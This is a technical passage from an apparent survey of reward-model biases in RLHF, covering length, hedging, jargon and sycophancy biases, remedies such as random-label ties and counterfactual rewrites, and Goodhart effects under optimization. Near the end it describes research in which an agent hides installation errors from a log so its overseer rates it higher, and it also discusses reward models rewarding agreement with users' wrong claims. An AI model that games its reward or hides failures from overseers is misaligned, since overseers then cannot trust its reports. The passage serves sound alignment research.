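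The results for individual features are more mixed. The preference for structure rose from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the models. But people also prefer lists when little else differs, so the models may have learned a real preference that other differences obscured in the training pairs. The labels and the models were both nearly neutral on jargon, while people clearly disliked it once it was isolated. Jargon may have got credit for the content around it, because technical terms tend to come with better-informed answers in ordinary data. This would be goal misgeneralization, and the same could be true of length.

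The human judgements are also noisy. For length, the paper reports an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority. The models contradicted the majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and many of these were probably near-ties. On jargon, the models contradicted the majority more than half the time. If they had chosen jargon just as often but at random, they would have contradicted it about 49% of the time, so their choices on those pairs were almost unrelated to what people preferred.

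### Five reward models under controlled tests

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, and four newer ones that score near the top of RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench. Most of the tests use questions with checkable answers, which makes it easier to hold quality fixed.

The length test used school maths problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one at 477. A model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in either version. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short and much better when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training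 data to remove a bias toward length and seem to have overcorrected.

The correlation between length and score would have suggested the opposite. In RewardBench2, longer responses tended to score higher even on Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues count as overcorrected. The correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. The two tests used different prompts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a team that saw only the correlation might well have penalized length further and made the overcorrection worse.

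The hedging test checks for a mistake similar to the one the judge made on the Python pair. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models rated a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

They also found two biases that few teams would think to look for. The models preferred some positions in a list of answer options to others, with deviations of 2% to 28%. Their scores also correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. This correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual writing styles.

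### The same model before and after training

None of these tests shows where a bias came from, because a reward model starts as a pretrained language model and may already have the bias before reward training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a DeBERTa reward model. The model's developers had also trained one version on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

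GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features, and the researchers fitted the reward r of each response t with a regression:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here t(τ) is 1 if the response has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and αᵢ accounts for whatever the two responses to prompt i have in common. The coefficient βτ, called the feature imprint, is how many points a response gains from having the feature when the other listed features stay the same.

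Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale where rewards run from about −8 to 6. So this dataset made the model rely less on eloquence, which mostly affects how good a response looks. Without the model's earlier version for comparison, the remaining eloquence imprint of 0.81 would have seemed to come from the labels.

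An imprint is a correlation, so a feature missing from the list can distort it. The researchers therefore had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model had agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, and this fell to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect. When a rewrite made the preferred response less positive, the odds that the model would contradict a label it had agreed with before rose by 13%.

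### Agreement with the user's beliefs

The best-known bias in preference data is sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from those comparisons. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

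They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The 95% overstates the problem because the bare corrections were also less helpful. Another reward model had ranked each sycophantic response the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test was harder than one using ordinary output.

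Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a collection of choices by people in five countries.

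| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the earlier finding, much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with valid claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preference shown in this table is strongest when the user is wrong. The two datasets have similar overall gaps, so finding this difference required checking the claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

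Current reward models favour agreeing with the user even when doing so is clearly wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
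| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Each model could pick out the correct answer without the suggestion, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the first column. DeBERTa is a special case because even a correct suggestion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 60%. Any mention of an answer seems to confuse it, so its 63% is probably not all sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) likewise reports experiments in which learned rewards commonly favoured agreement.

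### What the tests can miss

Rewriting a response can change its quality. One example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lengthens a sentence about exercise by adding that people should do at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol, so the longer version contains new information. The paper's example of a vague response is also laid out under headings, so a model that preferred it might have been responding to the structure. In the appendix, the instruction for removing flattery is printed in place of the one for removing list structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs didn't isolate structure. Double rewriting doesn't fix these problems, because the changes come with the feature in one direction only. A careful judge should check a sample of the rewritten pairs and discard those whose responses are no longer equal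 in quality.

Some features are hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a detector trained to identify policies that exploit length bias also identified policies that exploit sycophancy, and vice versa. Training a policy to exploit one bias also made it exploit the other more.

A team can test only the features it has thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that distinguish preferred from rejected text. On RewardBench2, the search found length and formatting without any hint to look for them. It also found that apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one label in the safety questions. On the subset about following precise instructions, none of the search's 95 candidate features passed. This subset may have no such patterns, or the search may have had no way to express them.

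*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, edits the responses to test each reason, and keeps the reasons that pass on pairs where the model contradicts the human preference. This suits goal misgeneralization. But if the labels reflect what looks good to the judge, a model that has learned the judge's bias will agree with them, and the search will discard the pairs that would have exposed the bias. To find this bias, the search would first need careful labels in place of the ordinary ones.

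But relabelling can't reveal the errors that careful judges share with hurried ones. In the earlier example, the careful judge's impressions correlate with actual quality at 0.95 and the hurried judge's at 0.8. Relabelling then gives an estimate for ρ of 0.76 if their errors are unrelated, but 0.95 if the careful judge makes the same errors in a milder form. The shared errors also end up among the agreement pairs, where a reward model that copies them is scored as correct.

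The *SEAL* results show how hard this is to rule out. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still contradicted 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of all pairs. When it did have one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted the label both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labels. Where both models disagree with the human labels, the labels may be wrong, or both models may have picked up the same bias from similar training text, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

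A team can measure how much a careful judge misses by planting errors. They copy correct answers, insert one serious mistake into each copy without changing how it reads, and mix the pairs of correct and altered answers into the relabelling queue. If the judge prefers the altered answer in a fifth of these pairs, its labels aren't a reliable enough measure of actual quality on questions of that kind.

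## Changing the data to reduce reliance

When a reward model scores responses by how good they look instead of how good they are, its developers can change the training data. They can collect better labels, add correctly labeled pairs in which the worse response looks better, rewrite responses to vary a feature they can name, or add pairs of equally good responses. Only the last of these might work on features nobody has thought of.

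### A better judge for some of the labels

If a share p of the data is scored by experts who see actual quality, the weight on quality is p. Most teams can't hire such experts and have to use a careful but fallible judge instead.

Suppose a careful judge, whose impression correlates with quality at 0.95, rescores the whole dataset. The learner can read quality and the hurried impression J, but can't separately represent what the careful judge sees. It will then use J to predict any errors that the two judges share. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weights are

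$$w_J = r\sqrt{\frac{1-0.95^2}{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad w_Q = 0.95 - \rho\, w_J$$

With ρ = 0.8 and unrelated errors, the weights are 0.95 on quality and 0 on the hurried impression. With r = 0.9, they are 0.58 and 0.47, so the model still relies heavily on the hurried impression even though the team has paid for careful labels on every response.

So the choice of second judge matters. Giving the same person ten minutes instead of half a minute probably leaves r high. Running the code as the second judge produces errors that have little to do with tone, such as those caused by missing test cases.

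### Disagreement pairs with correct labels

Suppose the labels already follow quality, but the network measures quality with error. With ρ = 0.8 and an error variance of 0.25, the weights were 0.59 on measured quality and 0.33 on the impression. Adding correctly labelled disagreement pairs lowers the correlation in the data, which lowers the weight on the impression.

Reducing the learned reward's reliance on impression takes many disagreement pairs, in which the better response looks worse. If each label records how much better the winner is, raising these pairs from 20% of the data to 50% only lowers impression's weight to 0.23. Lowering it to zero would require raising them to 89%. The gaps in quality and impression are small in most disagreement pairs, so each one does little to offset an ordinary pair in which a much better response also looks much better. A few pairs with large gaps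 in opposite directions, such as an excellent but badly presented answer and a polished wrong one, lower the weight more than many pairs with small gaps.

This remedy fails if the hurried judge supplies the labels, because every added pair is then labeled wrong and gives the learner more evidence that quality doesn't matter.

### Rewriting a feature that has a name

We can make disagreement pairs instead of searching for them. For the `round(2.5)` question, we can rewrite the correct answer in a confident voice and the wrong one in a hesitant voice, or the reverse, and keep the label.

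Suppose a team adds a copy of every pair, with the difference in impression reversed and the difference in quality unchanged. Impression and quality are then uncorrelated across the combined data. If the labels are correct, the model's weight on impression falls to zero, even though the network still measures quality with error. The model ranks 85% of random pairs correctly, down from 87% without the copies. It still ranks 85% correctly if the original correlation reverses, while the model trained without the copies ranks only 74% correctly.

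This can work even when the original labels followed the impression. Each rewritten copy keeps the original label but gives the opposite impression, so the impression no longer predicts the label. Quality still predicts it, because about 80% of the original labels were right. The wrong labels now act as random errors instead of systematic ones, and the weights become 0.8 on quality and 0 on the impression.

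That result needs an editor who can reverse every feature that impressed the judge. If the judge liked confidence, length and certain formatting, and the team rewrites only for confidence, length and formatting will still predict the label. The rewrites also have to leave quality unchanged. Suppose a team pairs each response with a longer version and labels the two equally good. If the longer version gains 2 in impression but also 0.5 in quality, the learner can only score them equally by giving impression a negative weight, a quarter the size of its weight on quality. Some of the reward models that now penalize length too much may have been trained to do so in this way, though nobody has shown that they were.

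### Random labels on equally good responses

A tie is a pair of responses equal in actual quality. Moya and colleagues add ties to ordinary preference pairs, which they call strict preferences, and pick the "winner" of each tie by a coin toss. They leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Take two correct answers to the Python question, one confident and one hesitant, and a reward model that scores the confident one 1.2 points higher. If the coin favours the confident answer, the loss is 0.26. If it favours the hesitant one, the loss is 1.46. The average over both labels, for a score difference of m, is

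$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

The average loss over the coin's two outcomes is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69. The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the model loses more when the coin disagrees with it than it gains when the coin agrees. A label that agrees pushes the score difference up with a force of 0.23, and a label that disagrees pushes it down with a force of 0.77, so on average the difference shrinks.

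The two answers are equally good, so training can reduce the difference between their scores only by reducing the weight on confidence. The winner has to be chosen by coin toss, because always labelling the hesitant answer as the winner would teach the model to prefer hesitation. The training set also needs pairs that differ in quality, because ties alone would drive the weight on confidence to zero without teaching the model anything about quality.

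RRM, an earlier method for reward models by Liu and colleagues, gives neutral pairs a soft label of one half instead of a random winner. Each pair has the same average loss as it would if a fair coin flip chose the winner, but with less noise.

### How much the weight shrinks

Let α be the share of strict preferences in the mixture, λ₀ the average squared difference in the spurious feature across strict pairs, and σ² the same average across ties. Moya and colleagues show that, for small score differences, ties multiply the weight on spurious features by at most

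$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

With 30% ties that differ five times as much as strict pairs do (σ² = 5λ₀), the factor is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 0.32. It is 0.64 with 10% ties and 0.17 with 50%. If the ties differ no more than strict pairs do, 30% ties lower the factor only to 0.7, so how much the ties differ matters as much as how many there are.

The published proof needs an extra assumption about how ties interact with the correlation between features. Solving the equations for the quality weights before the spurious ones shows that the bound holds without this assumption for exact ties like these. With a single spurious feature, this also gives the exact factor. The formula is the same, except that λ₀(1 − ρ²), the part of the impression's variance that quality doesn't explain, replaces λ₀. At ρ = 0.8, this changes the factor from 0.32 to 0.14.

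If every strict label follows the hurried impression, making 30% of the data exact ties with σ² = 5λ₀ lowers the weight on the impression from 1 to 0.14 and raises the weight on quality from 0 to 0.68. The model then ranks 97% of random pairs correctly, up from 80%. Exact ties can therefore correct for bad labels as well as bad generalization, which is a stronger result than Thornley claims, but they are hard to get.

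The same ties also help when the labels are correct but the network estimates quality with error. If each tie is one answer written in two voices, the network's estimate of quality is the same for both versions, and only the impression differs. The weight on the impression falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and accuracy after a reversal rises from 74% to 84%.

Pairs of separate responses that happen to be equally good are much less useful for this problem. The network makes a different error in estimating the quality of each response, so its estimates differ even when the quality is the same. Random labels on these pairs therefore penalize reliance on the quality estimate as well as on appearance. If the ties are drawn at random from ordinary responses, the algebra shows that both weights shrink by the same proportion, whatever the share of ties, so the model ranks every pair exactly as it did without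 them.

This limits one of the method's main attractions. Moya and colleagues suggest that a team that doesn't know which features are spurious could build ties from responses to different prompts, which would vary many features at once. Such ties would help if the labels follow the impression, or if training stopped before the learner had learned to distinguish two nearly identical features. If the network relies on the impression because it can't read quality well, the ties help only if differences in the impression are larger, relative to the network's misreading of quality, among tied responses than among ordinary ones.

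### Results on a small network and a language model

In a test on the small neural network from the earlier shortcut experiment, ties made up 25% of the data. Accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%, and ordinary accuracy held up. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they didn't fell from about 70 percentage points to about 45, so much of the reliance remained. Ties helped little with small training sets and more with larger ones.

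The main text describes the ties in this experiment as approximate, but the listed settings describe exact ones, in which the researchers copied an example's causal features and flipped the sign of its spurious ones. If the settings are right, the experiment tests the method under nearly ideal conditions rather than on near-ties, because the tied examples differ in exactly the features that the test later reverses.

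In the hotel task, ties were pairs of hotels with almost equal utility. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best possible values for all the irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, these attributes correlated with utility as usual, so the two hotels hardly differed in them. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
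|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Training with non-informative ties also gave more than half of the gain under reversal. Moya and colleagues attribute this to weak regularization. It could also come from longer training, since the ties were added to the full set of strict pairs, and a learner that stopped early would have benefited from almost any extra steps. A run with the same number of extra strict pairs would show which explanation is right.

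A small remaining reliance on the irrelevant attributes explains why the model with informative ties does better when the correlation is reversed than when it is removed. When the correlation is reversed, these attributes subtract a little from the better hotel's lead on every pair, and the better hotel usually keeps its lead. When the correlation is removed, they vary at random and sometimes add up to a large error. A rough model with two weights and some random error, fitted to the kept and reversed columns, puts 44% of the total weight on the irrelevant attributes without ties and 23% with informative ties. It predicts accuracies of 77% and 87% with the correlation removed, somewhat above the real 74% and 83%. Informative ties therefore seem to have halved the reliance, a smaller improvement than the jump from 64% to 87% with the correlation reversed suggests.

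Even a small share of ties improves accuracy substantially. In a sweep over five random seeds, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 percentage points, and raising their share to 50% added another 10.9. The results also varied less between seeds.

### Picking the most useful ties

A model learns nothing from a tie between two responses it already scores equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this in *Selective Tie Learning* to get the same benefit from fewer ties. They first train a model on strict preferences alone, then look at how it scores a pool of candidate ties.

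If a tie's responses differ by d in their spurious features and by m in their scores, the average push on the spurious weights is proportional to

$$\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

The simpler of the two rules keeps the ties with the largest score difference in either direction. It needs only the model's scores, so it takes little compute. The other rule estimates each tie's effect on reliance after the rest of the model has readjusted, which requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. It can identify the occasional tie that would increase reliance. Under a Gaussian assumption about how ties differ, the simpler rule is the best one that uses only the scores.

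On the hotel task, 500 ties chosen by score difference gave 92.1% accuracy under reversal, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. A second task, with more natural text, used pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe response always wins. The researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks, the simple rule did about as well as the more demanding one, or better.

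These ties come from a known edit, such as deleting the emojis from a response, so any score difference has to come from the spurious feature. When a judge picks the ties, a large score difference may instead mean that the judge was wrong and one response is better. Suppose 5% of a pool are such false ties, and their score differences spread three times as widely as those of true ties. If both follow normal distributions, nearly half of the top 5% by score difference are false ties. A team using this rule on judged ties would need to recheck the selected pairs.

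### Ties that are already in the data

In some datasets, many pairs contain two equally good responses, but the labels mark one as better. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) train a language model on a set of documents and then use DPO to help it recall them. Each pair contains a reference answer, which is preferred, and the model's own answer to the same question, which is rejected. On stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. They were rejected only because they weren't the reference answer, so ordinary DPO taught the model to avoid its own correct answers along with their style.

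Yamamoto and Kawahara have another language model find the pairs whose answers agree on the facts. They then reverse the labels on those pairs instead of randomizing them. If a share p of the pairs has a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When p is one third, there are two reversed pairs for every ordinary one. Each reversed pair counts half as much as an ordinary pair, so the pushes towards and away from the reference style cancel. Random labels would only weaken the push towards that style.

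The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the difference in style is the same for every pair. It removes the difference in average style between winners and losers, but not the correlation between style and correctness. The earlier formula for the DPO weights implies that this correlation would eventually push the weight on the preferred style below zero. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method depends on stopping before the model has changed much.

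Accuracy on QuALITY rose from 56.2% to a peak of 59.2% during training and ended at 58.0%. None of nine settings of ordinary DPO with filtering gained more than 0.6 points. SamPO, which corrects only for length, gained 1.1 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from other aspects of style. Over three seeds, the best accuracy averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75, so the gain is real but modest. On AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.2%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 73.8%. That experiment used one seed, and the same model, gpt-5-mini, identified the ties and graded the final answers. The researchers didn't compare reversed labels with random ones, so it is unclear how much the reversal itself adds.

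The scoring of the QuALITY pairs also hints at how reliable judged ties are. The judging model rated 89% of the multiple-choice pairs as nearly equivalent when it saw only the question and the two answers. About 36% of those pairs lost that rating once the model could also read the story. Some of the drop comes from a stricter scoring rule that discounts generic answers, so fewer than 36% may have been false ties. But a judge without the source text can clearly rate two answers as equal when they aren't.

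### Ties chosen by a fallible judge

Nobody observes actual quality, so in practice a tie is a pair that some judge finds equal. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties work almost as well as exact ones in a linear model, but the small differences in quality that remained in their test were unrelated to the differences in spurious features. A judge's mistakes may be related to those differences in spurious features.

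The commenter under the tie-training post proposed pairs that tie on the careful judge's impression, here called K. We can work out what varies among these ties if K, J and quality follow a joint normal distribution. With r again the correlation between the two judges' errors, the correlation between their impressions is

$$c = 0.95 \times 0.8 + r\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.8^2)} \approx 0.76 + 0.187\,r$$

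Holding K fixed leaves 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) of the variance in quality and a fraction 1 − c² of the variance in the hurried impression. The remaining covariance between the two is 0.8 − 0.95c.

| Correlation between the judges' errors, r | Variance left in the hurried impression | Ratio to the variance left in quality | Correlation between impression and quality among ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 4.3 | 0.38 |
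| 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.8 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.4 | −0.71 |

When the errors are independent, the ties are close to what the commenter hoped for. Among them, the hurried impression varies over four times as much as quality, so random labels mostly penalize reliance on the impression. When the errors are correlated at 0.9, the impression varies only 1.4 times as much as quality, and the better response usually looks worse.

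The negative correlation between quality and impressiveness comes from choosing pairs that the careful judge rates equal. If one response in such a pair is better, the careful judge must have made an error in favour of the worse one. A hurried judge who shares that error will also find the worse one more impressive. For a model that relies on both quality and impressiveness, the two then partly cancel, so the responses get similar scores and training on the tie barely changes either weight. Ties from the careful judge therefore have the least effect on pairs where both judges make the same error.

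We can also calculate where the learner ends up, if it can represent the careful impression as well as the other two features. Suppose a share α of the data consists of random pairs labelled by the hurried impression, and the rest consists of ordinary pairs that tie on K, with random labels. For small score differences, the learned score is

$$\alpha J + (1-\alpha)\,c\,K$$

Adding ties shifts the model from relying on the judge's hurried impression towards relying on the careful one, but the model still gives actual quality no weight of its own. Thornley conceded this limit in the comments on the post.

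If the careful judge were instead used in the ordinary way, to score a share 1 − α of the random pairs, the result would be αJ + (1 − α)K. This is almost the same as the formula's result, with slightly more weight on K. The table shows the share of random pairs each model would rank correctly with α = 0.7. The hurried judge ranks 79.5% correctly and the careful judge 89.9%.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | 30% ties from the careful judge | 30% scores from the careful judge |
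|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.9 | 82.7% | 82.8% |

When a team's labels reflect hurried impressions, careful scores are therefore at least as good as careful ties, and they are easier to collect because almost any pair works. Ties are better when someone can make them easily, by rewriting one response in two styles, or can give them much more contrast than ordinary pairs have.

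If the labels already follow actual quality, ties from a fallible judge can do some harm. The same calculation with Q in place of J gives 0.7Q + 0.285K, so the ties introduce the careful judge's errors into a model that had none. The model then ranks about 3% of random pairs wrongly, a small harm that a team might accept to guard against reliance on features it hasn't tested.

### Separating features inside the reward model

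Some methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and change how the model represents them. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues presented in 2024 to counter length bias, uses a reward model with two outputs built on the same internal features. The sum of the two outputs has to predict the preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other one.

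This works under two assumptions: that the team can measure the proxy, and that actual quality is uncorrelated with it. Length may come close to meeting the second one on some prompts. The impression doesn't. Suppose the labels equal actual quality and we apply the same method to J. The discarded output takes ρJ, and the remaining one is

$$Q - \rho J$$

At ρ = 0.8, this score penalizes responses for looking good and ranks only 70% of random pairs correctly, which is worse than following the impression alone. If the labels equal the impression, the discarded output accounts for them entirely and leaves nothing for the score. A score that tracked quality perfectly would still correlate with the impression, so forcing a score to be uncorrelated with a feature is different from making it ignore that feature. Ties and counterfactual rewrites avoid this problem because they require equal scores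 only when quality is equal.

Removing a model's reliance on one proxy can also increase its reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, argues that correcting one bias can move optimization to another. Adding a second proxy to the two-feature model shows how this could begin. Suppose that confidence and formatting each correlate with quality at 0.8 and are otherwise unrelated, and that the network's direct estimate of quality has an error variance of 0.25. With correct labels, each proxy gets a weight of 0.26. If rewrites remove all reliance on confidence, the weight on formatting rises to 0.33. The correction was still worth making because total reliance has fallen, but a test of confidence alone would show complete success even though formatting had become a better target for a policy. After each correction, a team should rerun the tests for every feature on its list,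 including those that previously looked harmless.

### When no labelled pair can tell the features apart

All of these remedies need some pair that quality and the proxy would rank differently, and on hard tasks a team may not have one. This is the ρ = 1 case again, in which a model that relies on the proxy fits the data as well as one that relies on quality.

In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024), Sam Marks proposes using internal computations to tell apart two classifiers that agree on every available input, where one uses the intended feature and the other an unintended one. The same information could then be used to repair the bad classifier by switching off the parts that respond to the unintended feature.

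Marks and colleagues tried this with short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier trained to predict the profession relied mostly on gender. The researchers broke the language model's internal activity into many simpler features, ranked them by their effect on the classifier, and had a person judge from examples what each one responded to. They then switched off those that seemed to be about gender. On a balanced test set, accuracy at predicting the profession rose from about 60% to about 90%, even though the correction used no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

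In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied the idea during training. They fine-tuned language models while blocking internal directions that a person or another model had marked as irrelevant or undesirable. In one case, a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the marked directions cut such answers about tenfold, without using any examples of the desired behaviour outside the training task.

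Both experiments assume that the model represents the wanted and unwanted features separately, that the method for breaking up its activity finds them, and that whoever inspects the results can tell which is which. Gender and profession are easy to tell apart from examples, but features for "this code is correct" and "this code looks correct to a reviewer" may respond to almost the same examples, and the person inspecting them is a fallible judge too. Neither experiment tested a reward model trained on human preferences, which is the case that matters most here. A sensible trial would start with a reward model whose reliance on a planted proxy is already known, hide every disagreement pair from the people inspecting it, and see whether they can find the proxy.

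## Checking what happens when a policy is trained on the learned reward

A reward model that ranks ordinary responses well can still fail once developers train a policy on it. The correlation ρ applies to one set of responses, usually ones a model wrote before this training. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including kinds that were too rare to affect the measured ρ.

### Choosing the best-looking response

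Best-of-n selection is the simplest form of optimization. A model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the impression J and, as before, Q and J follow a joint normal distribution with ρ = 0.8. The expected J of the best-looking of 100 responses is 2.51 standard deviations above average. The expected quality at any given J is ρJ, so the chosen response has an expected Q of 0.8 × 2.51 = 2.01. Quality still improves a great deal, but more slowly than appearance.

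The correlation falls even in this harmless case. The chosen responses all look good, so J varies much less among them than before selection, while the part of quality that J doesn't track varies just as much. Among best-of-100 responses, ρ is about 0.50, and a judge who goes by J picks the worse of two responses about a third of the time.

### When the errors have heavy tails

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. We can write the impression as 0.8Q + 0.6E, where Q is quality and E is the part unrelated to quality. If E follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between impression and quality is still exactly 0.8, but selection gives very different results than it does when E is normal.

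| Responses to choose from (n) | Expected J, normal errors | Expected Q, normal errors | Expected Q, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.39 |

When errors in the score are normally distributed, a response usually needs both high quality and a favourable error to score extremely well. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score more likely comes from one enormous error, and the response itself is close to average in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors independent of quality. As the score required for selection rises, expected quality returns to its starting level if the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, but keeps rising if the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper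 limit.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy's responses are under it than under the starting policy, measured in nats. If the learned reward's errors have heavy tails, the penalty can be too small. Suppose the starting policy produces some response with probability e⁻²⁰, and its score is 1,000 points too high. Producing it 1% of the time adds 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.01 × (20 − 4.6) = 0.15 nats.

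The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested don't seem to have this problem. Their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would give an unusually high score. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. A stronger search might do better, and both models are now old.

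Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In one of the paper's counterexamples, responses of ordinary quality (within one standard deviation of average) get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get no error. The score is right on average at every level of quality, and its correlation with quality is 0.52. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary responses, so selecting harder eventually stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that quality fell when they optimized hard against small reward models.

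### Faults that improve the impression

The damage is greatest when the same choice lowers quality and improves the judge's impression. Suppose a program ignores every error and keeps running, so a judge who runs it sees no warnings. If ignoring errors raises J by 3 and lowers Q by 3, and one response in 1,000 does this before training, ρ falls from 0.80 to 0.78, a change too small to detect by relabelling 1,000 pairs.

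Among 10,000 responses, about ten have the habit. The best-looking of those is usually selected, and its quality is about 1.7 standard deviations below average. Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it can produce the habit in every response, which raises average J by 3 and lowers average Q by 3.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges who see only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value and o(s) the part the judge sees. The judge's beliefs B about what lies behind an observation determine the impression:

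$$J(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

If each s always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons, RLHF leads to the policy with the highest average J. This is the earlier derivation with an added explanation of where the judge's error comes from.

In the paper's first example, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −2 if the error shows and −3 if the agent hides it, and that not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or didn't try. A judge who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values an empty log at −0.3, so hiding the error looks better than showing it. Hiding looks worse only if the judge puts that chance above two thirds. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with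 their own numbers and found that the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

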